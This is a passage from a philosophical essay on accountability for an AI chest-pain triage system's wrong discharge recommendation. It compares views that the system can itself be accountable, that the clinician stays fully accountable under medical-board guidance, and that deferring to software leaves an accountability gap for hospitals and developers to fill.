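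That amendment would still exclude the chest-pain system. The people involved with it, including its developers and the managers who bought it, can take up the patient's complaint only on behalf of the manufacturer or the hospital, so that organisation answers for the decision, not the system. The amendment also does not explain why an organisation's ability to respond to reasons must come from conscious members, and philosophers who compare AI systems with group agents dispute that it must.

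## The view that an AI system can hold a place in accountability

People who would give the chest-pain system a place in the inquiry disagree about what that place is. Some call the system accountable in a sense that doesn't include blame. Others would direct some of our usual responses to wrongdoing at it. Still others say its status depends on how people treat it, or would give it duties by statute. An argument that refutes one of these proposals often does not refute the others.

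### Accountable but not to blame

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) argue that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. Their method starts from a "level of abstraction", the set of features that somebody chooses to observe for some purpose. At a given level, a thing is an agent if it is interactive (it responds to its surroundings), autonomous (it can change its state without an outside stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which it changes state).

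Floridi (2013) restates the argument with a hospital example in *The Ethics of Information*. Someone watches two carers, H and W, through a security system. Both record a patient's condition, make flexible decisions about her surroundings, and revise their procedures based on which treatments worked. H kills the patient, while W cures her. One carer is a human and the other is a program, but the observer cannot tell which is which. Floridi concludes that both are moral agents because, in his view, an agent is moral if it can cause moral good or evil.

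The chest-pain system may not qualify as an agent. Floridi says that a hospital thermostat that also monitors patients' well-being is interactive but neither autonomous nor adaptive, and that it would become an agent only if it could regulate its own criteria. A program that its developers froze before release is like that thermostat, while one that keeps adjusting itself to the hospital's results is more like the version that would count as an agent.

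Even then, whether the system counts as a moral agent depends on who is looking at it. Floridi accepts that a learning program stops looking adaptive once somebody can read its code and see it following rules. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a 2008 reply, uses this point against him and Sanders, arguing that a system with unmodifiable rules is not a moral agent when viewed from the designer's level, and that its designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. This is a problem for Floridi's view in a hospital inquiry, because the panel can ask for the designer's view as well as the doctor's. The system might then be a moral agent for the doctor, who can't see inside it, but a mere mechanism for the panel. Floridi does say that people must justify their choice of level by their purpose, but a panel that wants to know who owes the patient an account has good reason to look inside.

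Floridi holds that a party is morally accountable for an outcome if it is the source of it and the outcome is morally good or bad. Responsibility, which makes praise and blame appropriate, also requires the right intentions. Floridi counts Oedipus, who killed his father despite trying not to, as accountable but not responsible. He concedes that blaming software would be ridiculous ("You do not scold your iPhone apps") and says that correcting it no more punishes it than building higher banks punishes a river that floods.

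In the emergency department, people would first agree on a tolerance for the system, such as a maximum rate of missed heart attacks. If the hospital found from the logs that the system had exceeded that rate, it could take any of the three steps that Floridi lists for immoral software: monitor and modify the system, disconnect it, or delete it without a backup. Floridi also asks whether censure should apply only to the copy that did wrong or to every copy. The same product might run in forty hospitals, and if all the copies behave identically, a reason to suspend one is a reason to suspend them all, which isn't true of graduates of the junior doctor's medical school.

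This procedure satisfies part of Bovens's definition, because the panel gets information, judges the system's performance against a standard, and can attach consequences to its judgement. But the technicians do all the explaining, and nobody justifies the discharge on the system's behalf. Since Bovens separates accountability from control, he would probably class the procedure as control. Floridi's "accountable" is close to what Hart called causal responsibility, with the added condition that the outcome matters morally.

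Floridi anticipates the objection that accountability without responsibility is empty. He points out that parents morally evaluate what small children do before the children are responsible for anything. The comparison only partly helps him, because parents correct a child partly so that she will one day be able to answer for herself, and hospitals don't correct software for that reason. His better argument is that a human culprit is hard to find, since teams write software, managers and testers shape it, and much of it relies on components from elsewhere. Calling the system the source of the harm at least gives the panel a place to start, though it doesn't give the patient anyone to talk to.

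### Which responses make sense for a machine

Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, focuses on the ways people hold one another responsible, and on which of these might also work on machines, more than on widening the class of agents. In a follow-up paper, he asks whether responsibility is a set of facts we can discover about somebody, or whether it depends on our reactions and interactions. If it depends on our reactions, we can ask which of them make sense for the chest-pain system before we settle what kind of thing it is.

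Tigard draws on Strawson's account of the reactive attitudes and on the kinds of responsibility that Watson and Shoemaker distinguished. In the discharge case, these kinds apply to the system to different degrees. If it regularly scores patients too low when they describe their pain in an unusual way, the error is attributable to it in a thin sense, because the error reflects a lasting feature of the system. The system is answerable only as far as an explanation tool can show what lowered the score. Accountability in Shoemaker's sense concerns regard for others, and it is hard to see what in a program that returns a number could count as regard or the lack of it.

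That leaves sanctions, such as suspending or retraining the system. Tigard thinks sanctions of some kind can work on AI systems, though he expects them to work less well on a system that has surpassed humans in general intelligence. He admits that the mechanisms he describes differ from the robust responsibility we ascribe to people, and that some philosophers will find an account based on consequences unsatisfying.

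On this version, the panel could do slightly more than on Floridi's. It could ask the explanation tool, for example, whether the score would have been higher if the patient had been ten years older. That resembles the questioning in Bovens's definition, and suspension could follow as a consequence. But for a justification, the panel needs to know why the score was good enough to send the patient home on, and knowing what would have changed the score doesn't explain that.

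### Status from relationships

Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, summarises the positions of Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, philosophers who question whether we must examine a being's inner attributes to determine its moral status. In 2009 Coeckelbergh proposed a theory of "virtual" moral agency, based on how people perceive a robot socially rather than on what the robot is in itself. In 2014 he argued that moral status should depend on the nature and structure of a being's interactions with people, not on inner attributes such as consciousness. Gunkel wrote in 2023 that human and artificial actors have become so entangled that we need to rethink agency and responsibility.

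This view is partly right. Nobody establishes that the junior doctor is conscious before asking her to explain herself. We treat her as a participant from the start, and that treatment is part of what gives her a place in the inquiry. If staff regularly asked what the chest-pain system thought, argued with it and cited it at handovers, they would be giving it a role that no blood-pressure monitor has. If the panel then questioned it, accepted its output as an account and suspended it, every step in Bovens's definition would have taken place, at least outwardly.

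But people can be wrong about what they are dealing with. A manufacturer could raise its product's status by giving it a name and a warm voice. One doctor may treat the system as a colleague while another treats it as a measuring instrument. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel could reply that they mean a shared practice, not anyone's passing impression, but then we would need to know what that practice is.

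Reinecke, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms*, regard this as an open question. They propose measuring how far people extend their expectations of colleagues, teachers or friends to AI. They also cite evidence that people may act as though AI systems have desires, such as a desire for money, while saying that they have none. A patient might similarly shout at the hospital's terminal and say a minute later that it is only a program. It's unclear whether the shouting or the later statement would count as his relationship to it. Reinecke and colleagues also distinguish the norms people do apply from those they should apply, and a relational account of status has to connect the two.

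Coeckelbergh's 2014 argument, as Czyszczoń reports it, is also limited because it is about moral status, which bears most directly on how we should treat a being. An infant has moral status but cannot answer for anything. So even if relationships gave the chest-pain system some claim on the staff, we would need another argument to show that the patient has a claim on the system.

### Duties by statute

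*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on somebody's behalf, to refuse illegal actions. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) explains that the obstacle is that the law imposes duties only on persons. AI agents are not persons, so there is currently no law for them to follow.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose imposing legal duties on AI agents directly. They acknowledge that this would change who can have duties under the law, and compare the change to the invention of corporate personhood. They do not ask for AI agents to become legal persons. Hernandez Delgado's critique, *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), calls the resulting status legal actorship without legal personhood, meaning that the agent would have duties but not a person's full rights. She finds an existing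 parallel in Spanish law, which recognises certain entities that have no legal personality.

The chest-pain system only makes recommendations, so it has few chances to break the law. Suppose the hospital upgrades it to an agent that can order tests and issue discharge papers, and a statute requires a physician to review every discharge. A law-following agent would not issue the papers until a physician had reviewed the case. An auditor could compare the agent's record with the statute, and a regulator could suspend it for violations. The panel would then have an authoritative rule to judge by and a consequence to impose, but it would still lack a justification from the agent.

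Passing an act is not enough to create a rule-subject. An act imposing duties on cows would make O'Keefe's remark out of date, but it would not change how cows behave. An AI agent, unlike a cow, can process the text of the statute, and O'Keefe and colleagues rely on this difference when they say that frontier systems are already competent at reading, understanding and reasoning about laws. Reliable compliance may satisfy legislators, but for the agent to answer for a violation, it must be able to take a rule as a reason, and premise 3 of the opposing argument denies that it can.

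Comparing AI systems with companies is an attempt to get around this. In 2021, the philosopher Christian List compared AI systems with group agents and challenged the common view that machines cannot be responsible. If a company can answer for what it does without having a mind, perhaps software can too. Floridi likewise counts organisations as agents, because they interact with their employees, make internally determined changes and adapt their strategies.

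The comparison holds in the emergency department only if the system handles the patient's letter as the hospital's complaints committee does and keeps to any change it makes. The system would then meet Bovens's conditions about as well as many organisations do, except that nobody inside it would understand the letter. Opponents consider this exception decisive. List's side can fairly ask what the committee's understanding adds to its procedure. One answer is that members can notice faults in the procedure itself, such as ignoring patients who can't write letters. A program that can only run its procedure would miss such faults, but it is less clear that a language model would.

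### A system that can cite the guideline

Suppose the hospital replaces the old program with a language model that is given the department's guideline. The model recommends discharge. The junior doctor objects that the guideline requires a second blood test first. The model quotes the passage, agrees and changes its recommendation. Unlike the old program, the model receives the doctor's objection in words, and it seems to change its recommendation because of what those words mean. Developers also train some language models on written principles, so rules may have shaped the model itself as well as appearing in its input.

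This is the best evidence supporters of the view have, and the dispute is over whether the model follows the guideline or only conforms to it. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026), in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, defend the stricter position against Floridi by distinguishing behaviour from action. All behaviour has causes, but an action can also be explained by the agent's own reasons. For example, someone drinks a glass of milk because he believes it will quench his thirst. The paper argues that a diagnostic system can make decisions with serious moral consequences without understanding justice or harm, and that the system processes information and reacts according to algorithms somebody fixed in advance.

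The distinction is sound, but it works better against the original program than against the language model. "It changed its recommendation because the guideline requires a second test" has the same form as the explanation about the milk. We can also use it to predict that the model would have kept its recommendation if the guideline had been different. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri would reply that such talk is only metaphorical where there are no mental states. Floridi answers objections of this kind by arguing that we have no guaranteed access to other people's mental states either, and should judge agents by what we can observe. He overstates the parallel, since we know a great deal about how people form beliefs and very little of it applies to software. Still, anyone who says that the model lacks a belief should be able to explain what difference that makes.

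Researchers could test for some possible differences. They could give the model a guideline with the opposite rule and see whether its recommendation changes. If it doesn't, the passage the model quotes has no influence on its recommendation. They could also have the doctor object just as firmly on irrelevant grounds, for example that the patient is a friend of the director. A model that gives way to both objections is responding to pressure rather than reasons. It would also matter whether the model applies the rule to the next patient when nobody mentions it, and when nothing in the situation suggests a test. Hernandez Delgado examines whether the law-following proposal is technically feasible as well as its legal basis. She is right to examine both, because a duty to comply is of little use if training cannot make compliance last.

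Passing such tests wouldn't prove that the model follows the rule, since Wittgenstein's pupil passed every test up to 1000 before going wrong. But the hospital has nothing better than tests and conversation for deciding that a junior doctor follows the guideline, and it would be unfair to demand more from the model on this point alone. If a model passed all the tests, premise 3 would need a stronger defence than it has had.

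The model might still be unable to give an account of the discharge. When the panel questions the doctor, it assumes that the person explaining the decision also made it. A language model the hospital has attached to the old program would be explaining another system's score. Even a model that made the recommendation itself might have no access to how it did so, and might construct a plausible explanation from the log, as a colleague could from the doctor's notes. The manufacturer may also have replaced the model since the discharge. Floridi's question about copies then becomes a question of which system, if any, the panel is questioning.

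A model could also follow the guideline without recognising that the patient has a claim, like Darwall's man who never steps on anyone's foot but denies that anyone may demand this of him. One sign that a model did recognise the claim would be that it responded differently depending on who made or dropped a demand. The patient can withdraw his complaint but the hospital's lawyer can't withdraw it for him, so a model that treated both withdrawals alike would have missed what makes the complaint his. Opponents could say that a model which got this right had merely learned another pattern, but they would then have to explain what more the doctor does.

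### Sanctions, apologies and the company

A suspended doctor loses her income and perhaps her reputation, but suspended software loses nothing. This is no objection for Floridi, who never claimed that re-engineering was punishment. Tigard, crediting a reviewer, replies that we fine corporations even though it is implausible that they display the right sort of response. Bovens, too, requires only consequences, not punishment. These replies show that a sanction need not hurt the party that receives it. But a fine can change a hospital's conduct through managers who understand it and act differently, and the chest-pain system has no such people within it.

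An apology raises a similar problem. The language model at the terminal can say it is sorry without feeling remorse. So can a hospital, and patients may still value its apology if the hospital admits the fault and commits to doing better. This suggests that an apology doesn't always need remorse. It does need that commitment, which the model can't make if the manufacturer may replace it next month. The model's apology could even do harm if it satisfied the patient enough that he never complained to anyone who could change the guideline.

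In practice, the most serious worry is that companies will use their products to avoid blame. Czyszczoń reports the computer scientist Joanna Bryson's warning that treating machines as agents may shift blame from designers to the supposed autonomy of the algorithm. Bryson compares AI to a car, which can be very complex without being a moral person. The worry applies especially to Floridi's view, because he recommends dealing directly with the software instead of seeking its creator. If the panel deleted the chest-pain program and ended its inquiry there, the manufacturer would lose one installation without having explained anything.

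Tigard's version is safer because blame isn't a fixed quantity, so blaming a machine need not reduce the blame anyone else deserves. He holds that the attending practitioner should often take the blame for a medical error, even an unavoidable one. He also likens his account to earlier work by Helen Nissenbaum, who wanted strict liability and producer responsibility for computing. His paper's first note cites a 1983 newspaper report about a jury that awarded $10 million over a killing by a robot. The philosophical arguments on either side cannot settle whether people who call a system accountable go on to ask less of its maker, because that is a question about human behaviour.

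### Where the two sides disagree

The dispute with Floridi and Sanders is largely about the word "accountable". The substantive disagreement is over whether a system that can receive a patient's complaint can be influenced by it because the complaint is justified. If it can, the next question is whether the system owes the patient an answer, even though it may feel nothing and has nothing to lose.

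Experiments can help answer the first of these questions. Opponents should become less confident if a language model reliably revised its recommendations in response to good objections but not bad ones, including objections unlike any in its training, and applied the revisions to later patients. Supporters should become less confident if the rules that models cite turned out to have no effect on what they recommend.

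No experiment of this kind will show whether responding to reasons is enough. Opponents who think consciousness is also necessary still have to explain why without excluding the hospital. Supporters have to explain what it would mean for a system to owe the patient something he could insist on or waive. Neither result would refute the relational account, since it doesn't depend on what is inside the system. That account would be hard to defend if patients who had received a full explanation from the terminal still looked for a person to give them one.

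## The view that the clinician stays fully accountable

Supporters of this view think a patient who wants a person to explain the discharge is right to ask for the junior doctor, and that it is no defence for her to say she followed the software's recommendation. The guideline required her to enter her findings into the system, but not to follow its recommendation. In their view, she decided to let the system's estimate override her own suspicion, and she is as accountable for that as for any other decision.

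"Fully accountable" could mean two things. The first is that AI advice doesn't reduce what the doctor has to answer for, though the hospital and the manufacturer may also have to answer for their own parts. The second is that only the doctor has to answer for the decision. The arguments for the view support the first claim much better than the second.

Supporters often compare the software to a laboratory test. A doctor cannot repeat the chemistry behind a blood result, but she answers for what she does with it. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* likens a physician who negligently uses a flawed AI recommendation to one who misreads a diagnostic test. Supporters also compare the software to a colleague, since a junior doctor who takes a cardiologist's advice by phone still makes the discharge decision herself. Neither comparison is exact. A blood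 result is one finding that the doctor has to interpret, whereas the chest-pain system has already combined the findings into a recommendation. And the cardiologist, unlike the software, can defend his advice at the inquiry. Supporters can accept both differences, because the doctor still decided to rely on the software, even if that decision was harder to make well.

### Tracing the fault to an earlier choice

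A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we still blame him because he chose to drive after drinking. Philosophers call this tracing, which means looking for an earlier point at which someone had the control or knowledge they lacked at the moment of the harm.

On this argument, the doctor who discharged the patient didn't know the score was wrong, but her ignorance would be her own fault. She had chosen to rely on the system without finding out how often it misses heart attacks, or in which patients. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* uses the term "culpable ignorance" for cases where an agent should have known better, and concludes that ultimate responsibility generally lies with the treating clinician. It makes an exception for a fault in the technology that the clinician could not have foreseen or discovered, and it defines a fault as the AI not doing what it is supposed to do. This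 exception may not help the junior doctor, because a system that misses heart attacks at the rate its manufacturer advertised is doing what it is supposed to do, even when it misses one in her patient.

*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* points out that Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap was partly an attack on tracing, because he denied that we can trace a learning machine's errors back to the people who built or control it. Tracing the fault to the doctor avoids part of this problem. The drunk driver doesn't need to foresee which pedestrian he will hit, only that driving drunk is dangerous. Similarly, the doctor doesn't need to predict this particular wrong score if she knew that the system sometimes gives wrong scores.

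But every test and every colleague is sometimes wrong, and relying on them is not reckless. Drunk driving is wrong even when nobody gets hurt, so when it does cause harm, the harm can be traced to a fault. The doctor's reliance on the system was a fault only if, for example, she had ignored a warning or never asked about its performance when she had the chance. If she had asked and received good figures, the harm could be traced only to bad luck. Several of the earlier choices were also not hers. Managers bought the system, somebody wrote it into the guideline, and her employer told her that it outperformed the average cardiologist. The harm could be traced to them instead.

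### Answering because of one's role

According to the argument from professional role, a doctor can be answerable for an outcome without having done anything wrong. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, takes the argument's main idea from the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, who holds that people are answerable for an outcome if they helped to cause it and had an obligation to prevent it.

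Kiener tests this on Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child. The driver broke no rule and could not reasonably have prevented the death, yet he should at least apologise to the family and explain what happened. By contrast, Kiener thinks that someone who opens a door and breaks a vase nobody would have expected behind it owes no explanation or apology. Drivers have an obligation to guard against hitting people, but nobody has a similar obligation to guard against vases behind doors.

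The junior doctor resembles the lorry driver. She took on a duty of care when she entered the profession, which plainly includes guarding against missed heart attacks in patients with chest pain, and she sent this patient home. Both conditions hold wherever the advice came from. She therefore owes him an explanation even if the inquiry finds nothing to blame her for. This also fits Bovens's definition of accountability, since an actor who faces possible consequences may still persuade the forum to clear her.

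This is a better argument than tracing, but it supports a weaker conclusion. A doctor who is answerable but blameless owes the patient an account and perhaps an apology, but her employer can't infer from this that she is at fault or deserves a suspension. The hospital also meets Kiener's two conditions, because it helped to cause the discharge and had its own obligation to prevent this kind of harm, so it owes the patient an account too.

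### Whether AI opens a gap at all

A responsibility gap would mean that the doctor is less accountable, so one way to defend full accountability is to deny that the gap exists. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, objects that pessimists and optimists about the gap both assume that technology creates one. The pessimists want to scale back AI systems or stop building them because of the gap, and the optimists think we can bridge it.

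Part of his case concerns the purpose of holding people responsible. In a passage that *Find the Gap* quotes, he observes that when we tell people they have done wrong, or even punish them, we don't necessarily think they deserve to suffer. Very often we want them to learn from their mistakes and not repeat them. That aim makes sense even if nobody could have predicted the machine's output. The panel could ask the doctor why she gave her own suspicion so little weight, tell her what it would have expected, and try to make sure she handles the next low score differently. *Find the Gap* applies the idea to the people who design and use a system, because they can appreciate moral reasons and the machine cannot.

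This shows that an inquiry can be useful after the harm. Matthias could agree and still ask who can justly bear responsibility for the harm itself. Tigard's point is an answer to this question only if being responsible just means being a suitable target for such practices. And if the aim is to improve the future, the most suitable target might be the manager who can change the discharge threshold, because a better-informed junior doctor will protect only her own patients.

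Giubilini is more cautious and sets aside the question of whether a doctor is responsible when she accepts a wrong diagnosis from an AI system. He argues that we cannot tell whether AI creates a responsibility gap in medicine until we have said what doctors were responsible for before AI. He limits the discussion to cases where a human makes the final decision, as the junior doctor does. Drawing on the philosopher Anna Strasser, he adds that a tool cannot take over whatever moral responsibility its user loses.

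His approach helps show where the disagreement lies. If a doctor's responsibility meant only being blameworthy for what she knew and controlled, opaque software could reduce it without making anyone else responsible. If it also includes owing patients an explanation because she is their doctor, she still has that duty when she uses the software. The role argument therefore closes the gap in answerability but leaves open whether there is a gap in blame.

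### What professional bodies expect of doctors

Medical regulators have mostly adopted some form of this view. In the United States, state boards license and discipline doctors. Their national association, the Federation of State Medical Boards, published *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), which calls physicians "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and says that boards should hold them accountable for any resulting harm. Payne (2024), in *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors*, notes that doctors remain responsible even if the hospital supplied the system.

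Under the policy, a doctor can't ignore a result once the system has produced it. If she follows the recommendation, she should be prepared to give her rationale. Following it without one may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. If she departs from it, she should document why, and the reason should generally be that the recommendation itself would have fallen below that standard.

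The FSMB doesn't want to ban systems too complex for people to understand, since they may benefit patients. It accepts that a doctor may be unable to explain step by step how such a system reached its output, but still expects her to offer a "reasonable interpretation" of how it did so and to explain why following the output met the standard of care.

The junior doctor could try to explain the score by saying that the patient's age and normal first blood test probably lowered it. But she would be guessing, and a plausible guess about a system she cannot inspect is poor evidence that the system was right about this patient. The other half of the demand, that she explain why relying on the system was acceptable practice, is more sensible. She could cite the system's record in patients like hers, if somebody had shown it to her. FSMB says that hospitals and others who select these tools should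 give physicians education about them and access to performance reports.

FSMB also points out that state boards regulate only licensed physicians, not the tools they use, so their rules will naturally focus on what doctors answer for. FSMB's policy is good evidence of what a board would ask the junior doctor, but it does little to show that nobody else should have to answer.

In the United Kingdom, the General Medical Council (GMC) regulates doctors but not medical devices. Its *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* holds doctors responsible for the decisions they take when using AI. The GMC also recognises that many doctors have no part in developing or buying these systems, and it expects the developers, employers or doctors who created, tested or updated a system to remain responsible for that work once the system is in use. In the GMC's view, then, the junior doctor is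 still fully accountable for her decision, but she is not the only one accountable.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which lobbies for physicians and patients, adopted policies on AI in 2018 and 2019 and took a first step towards updating them in November 2023, after large language models arrived. The AMA wants new policy to ensure that such tools are designed, developed and deployed ethically and transparently, and much of that work happens long before a doctor sees any output.

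When the Medical Council of New Zealand announced its *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026), it told doctors that they remain responsible for all their clinical decisions and should satisfy themselves that a tool is safe and suitable for the patient. The guidance covers software that analyses images or text as well as software that can act autonomously. British family doctors still have no national guidance tailored to AI in general practice, according to the Royal College of General Practitioners' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The college expects a new regulatory framework for AI in healthcare this year.

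American guidance may change. FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) announces a workgroup to review the 2024 policy and draft recommendations, with particular emphasis on AI tools that work with limited or no direct physician supervision. The 2024 policy fits those tools worst because it assumes a physician has considered the output and can say why she followed it.

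Complaints about AI have begun to reach regulators. Patient Safety Learning (2026) reports that the UK's Nursing and Midwifery Council received its first four AI-related referrals in 2025 and one more so far in 2026, and that one of the five has gone to a full investigation. Five referrals are far too few to show how regulators will treat a nurse or doctor who deferred to AI.

### What clinicians and patients say

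Clinicians in recent studies mostly expect to answer for what they do with AI advice, though many attach conditions. In *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, a UK study with 40 participants from a single NHS trust, most of those interviewed placed ultimate responsibility on the clinician. Twenty-eight participants were clinicians, but only 6 of them were doctors, and many of the other clinicians worked in laboratories.

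*Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement* reports on seven focus groups with 38 intensive-care nurses in Istanbul. The nurses treated authority and accountability as inseparable. They found a recommendation useful only if they could question, verify, delay or override it. One said that nurses already question doctors' orders, so they could hardly follow an AI system directly. About four in five said they rarely used AI for problems in intensive care. The researchers had them discuss invented scenarios, so their answers show how they think they should behave more than how they do.

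In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a study from a university hospital in Liège, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 patients and then held interviews and focus groups with 16 patients and 11 physicians. Of the patients surveyed, 45 percent were willing to have AI tools used in their diagnosis and 45 percent were unsure. Among those unsure or unwilling, 48 percent rated accountability and error as a high concern.

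In the discussions, participants consistently held physicians responsible, and they found an AI system's errors less acceptable than a physician's. One patient said, "Responsibility must not be left unclear. There has to be a physician behind it." The physicians were less comfortable with this, because they would answer for a system they could not modify or audit. A radiologist complained that the software "will never say that it doesn't know", whereas the junior doctor could have told her patient that she didn't know.

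These are small local studies, but they fit the role argument well, since the Belgian patients wanted a person behind the decision wherever the advice came from. The Istanbul nurses' position helps supporters less than it seems to, because the nurses accepted accountability assuming they would keep the power to check and refuse. If a hospital took that power away, their reasoning would count against holding them accountable.

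Doctors' confidence seems to depend on who asks them and what they are asked about. The GMC's *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine* reports that doctors who had used AI in the past year felt confident about managing its risks. Nazem (2026), in *AI in the NHS must support doctors*, published by the medical defence organisation MDDUS, reports doctors' concern that poorly implemented tools could leave them responsible for errors in AI output.

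### Interpreting the output together

Regulations often require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who controls the important decisions, without specifying what this person should do. Salloch and Eriksen (2024), in *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, suggest that the clinician should reason about the output with the patient. They take the idea from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who interprets Kant as describing reasoners as "fellow workers". Fellow workers listen to one another, try to see the point of what others contribute, and don't settle questions by force or rank.

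Salloch and Eriksen go further than shared decision-making, in which the doctor supplies the evidence and the patient supplies his preferences. They want the patient to help work out what is true as well. He doesn't need much medical knowledge for this, because his main contribution is to ask questions that the doctor has to answer. They cite research on accountability that found people think in a more balanced way when they know they must give reasons but don't know which reasons will be accepted.

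In the emergency department, the doctor would tell the patient that she had suspected a heart attack but that the system rates one as unlikely. He might ask what had made her suspect it. She would have to describe what she saw and explain why it no longer worried her, and might find that she couldn't. He might also mention that his brother died of a heart attack at 45, a fact the system had no field for.

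Salloch and Eriksen offer this partly as a remedy for automation bias. They report that warning clinicians about the bias and making them more accountable have both had little success, which counts against defending full accountability on the ground that it makes doctors careful. They think a patient's questions put a different, more dynamic kind of pressure on the doctor. This is plausible, but they don't cite an experiment that tested it. They add that the patient would not become liable for the result, since we can treat someone as responsive to reasons without making him a target for sanctions. The doctor would still answer for the discharge, and the conversation would help her explain it better.

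In one of the commentaries published with the article, Søren Holm and Thomas Ploug raise the inequality of knowledge between the parties. They start by observing that most of us accept that a car mechanic knows more about engines than we do. A customer can question the mechanic about the gearbox but may not be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. A frightened man who hears that the software outperforms the average cardiologist may just feel reassured. Salloch and Eriksen acknowledge the inequality and can reply that a naive question may still make the doctor stop and think. But if neither doctor nor patient can find out why the system gave this score, their conversation won't explain it. Salloch and Eriksen concede that doctors may not get enough information from the screen, and they support designs that show the relevant data beside each recommendation.

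### When checking is impossible

Most versions of the view assume that the doctor should have checked the advice, but in this case it is hard to say how she could have. She could not see inside the system. She could have examined the patient again, but she would still have been relying on her own judgement, which her employer had told her was worse than the software's. *Ethics of AI in Radiology*, a literature review, cites claims that radiologists remain responsible for a diagnosis even if they "might be validating something unknown". But signing off on something unknown is not checking it, and a doctor can't be blamed for failing to carry out a duty that nobody could carry out.

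Supporters can reply by demanding less of the doctor. Verdicchio and Perin propose a "principle of confidence", which already applies to drivers and surgical teams. People in a shared activity may assume, without constant checking, that the others are meeting their duties of care unless there are concrete signs that somebody is failing. Verdicchio and Perin hold that software has no duties of care, so the doctor's confidence must be in the people who built and installed it. She can fulfil the duty that remains, because she only has to respond to signs of trouble. It is debatable whether her suspicion counted as such a sign, though a worrying ECG would count for more than a vague feeling.

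*Responsibility beyond design* lists other duties that don't involve checking each output. Physicians should know what range of outputs is reasonable, notice when their own skills are declining, and watch for a fall in the system's accuracy. A radiologist who has used the same product for years could do all this. A junior doctor who spends a few months in the department and rarely hears what happened to the patients she discharged would struggle to notice that the system has started missing heart attacks. The hospital would have to monitor the system's accuracy instead.

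A blunter reply is that a clinician who cannot check a system should say so or not use it. The GMC's guidance lends this some support, since it expects doctors to work within the limits of their competence and to raise the matter if a system they are "being asked to use" may put patients at risk. On this view, the junior doctor was wrong to act on advice she couldn't assess without telling anyone.

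The junior doctor had no real choice about using the system. The department's guideline required it, and she could refuse to enter her findings only by defying the people who supervise her and write her references. FSMB writes that physicians accept responsibility "once a physician chooses to use AI", which describes a doctor who runs her own practice better than a junior doctor in a department. New Mexico Medical Board's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2024) does not assume a choice and applies its expectations "regardless of who introduces AI into the practice". That is clear, but it leaves a junior doctor answering for a purchase she had no part in.

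She had more choice about what to do with the result. She could have kept the patient for a second blood test, phoned the consultant, or told the patient that she and the system disagreed. None of these required her to understand how the system worked. The panel can fairly ask why she did none of them, and it may or may not accept that the department was busy. If the consultant never picked up the phone, or if colleagues mocked doctors who overrode the software, the panel should expect less of her and more of the department. Either way, she would be answering for keeping quiet about her doubt, not for the system's reliability, which she had no means of judging.

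The reply is much weaker when applied to the doctor in Holm and colleagues' original version of the case, who had no contrary opinion. She had no doubts to report and no sign of trouble to act on. She could only have told her consultant that she could not check the system's advice. That would have been equally true for every other patient she saw that day, and the hospital already knew it when it installed the software.

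## The view that deference leaves a gap others must fill

A doctor who had no doubts can still tell the inquiry why she relied on the software, but she can't explain why it rated this patient as low-risk, and perhaps nobody can. On the fourth view, somebody owes the patient that explanation too, and making the doctor answer for everything hides the fact that it is missing. Supporters of this view want the hospital, the developer and others to answer for part of the decision.

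### Deferring to a consultant and deferring to software

Suppose the junior doctor had phoned the consultant instead of using the software. She describes the pain, reads out the ECG and the first blood result, and says she suspects a heart attack. He tells her the pain sounds muscular and the patient can go home. She trusts his judgement over her own and discharges the patient, with the same outcome.

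The inquiry would then have two people to question. She would have to explain what she told the consultant and whether she left anything out. He would have to explain why he thought the pain was muscular and why he didn't come down to examine the patient. The panel could decide that his reasons were poor and sanction him. It might clear her, although it wouldn't have to, because a junior doctor who follows plainly dangerous advice still answers for following it. Part of the accountability has passed to the consultant along with the judgement. When she defers to software, she gives up the judgement in much the same way, but the software takes on none of the accountability. The argument runs as follows:

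1. A doctor who defers can account for her decision to defer, but not for the judgement she adopted.
2. If she deferred to a consultant, he can account for that judgement, and a forum can sanction him if he made it badly.
3. If she deferred to an AI system, the system cannot account for the judgement.
4. No other person or organisation made the judgement, so none of them automatically has to account for it.
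5. So deferring to an AI system leaves nobody to give part of the account that the patient is due, unless others take it on.

Premise 3 comes from the argument that an AI system is not a rule-subject. Someone who rejects that argument for a language model could still accept the premise for the original chest-pain system, which cannot receive questions.

Premise 2 needs some care, because a junior doctor may be no better at judging a cardiologist's reading of an ECG than at judging the software's. Smith, Birchley and Ives (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, say that doctors can question a colleague's reasoning because they have the same information and are on "a level cognitive playing field", but that is hardly true of these two doctors. It matters more that somebody else, such as another cardiologist on the panel, can judge the cardiologist's reading.

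Consultants can be opaque too. The philosopher Alex London has pointed out that doctors often assess a patient as a whole, without documenting their reasoning well or making it clear to others. A consultant who can say only that the man "didn't sound like a heart attack" has given a poor account, but the panel can tell him so, and he has to face the consequences of having no better one. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on human reasoning being transparent.

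Premise 4 is the most disputable. A company built the system that produced the low score, and the hospital told its staff to trust it. Whether that makes either responsible for the score depends on how much control and knowledge they had.

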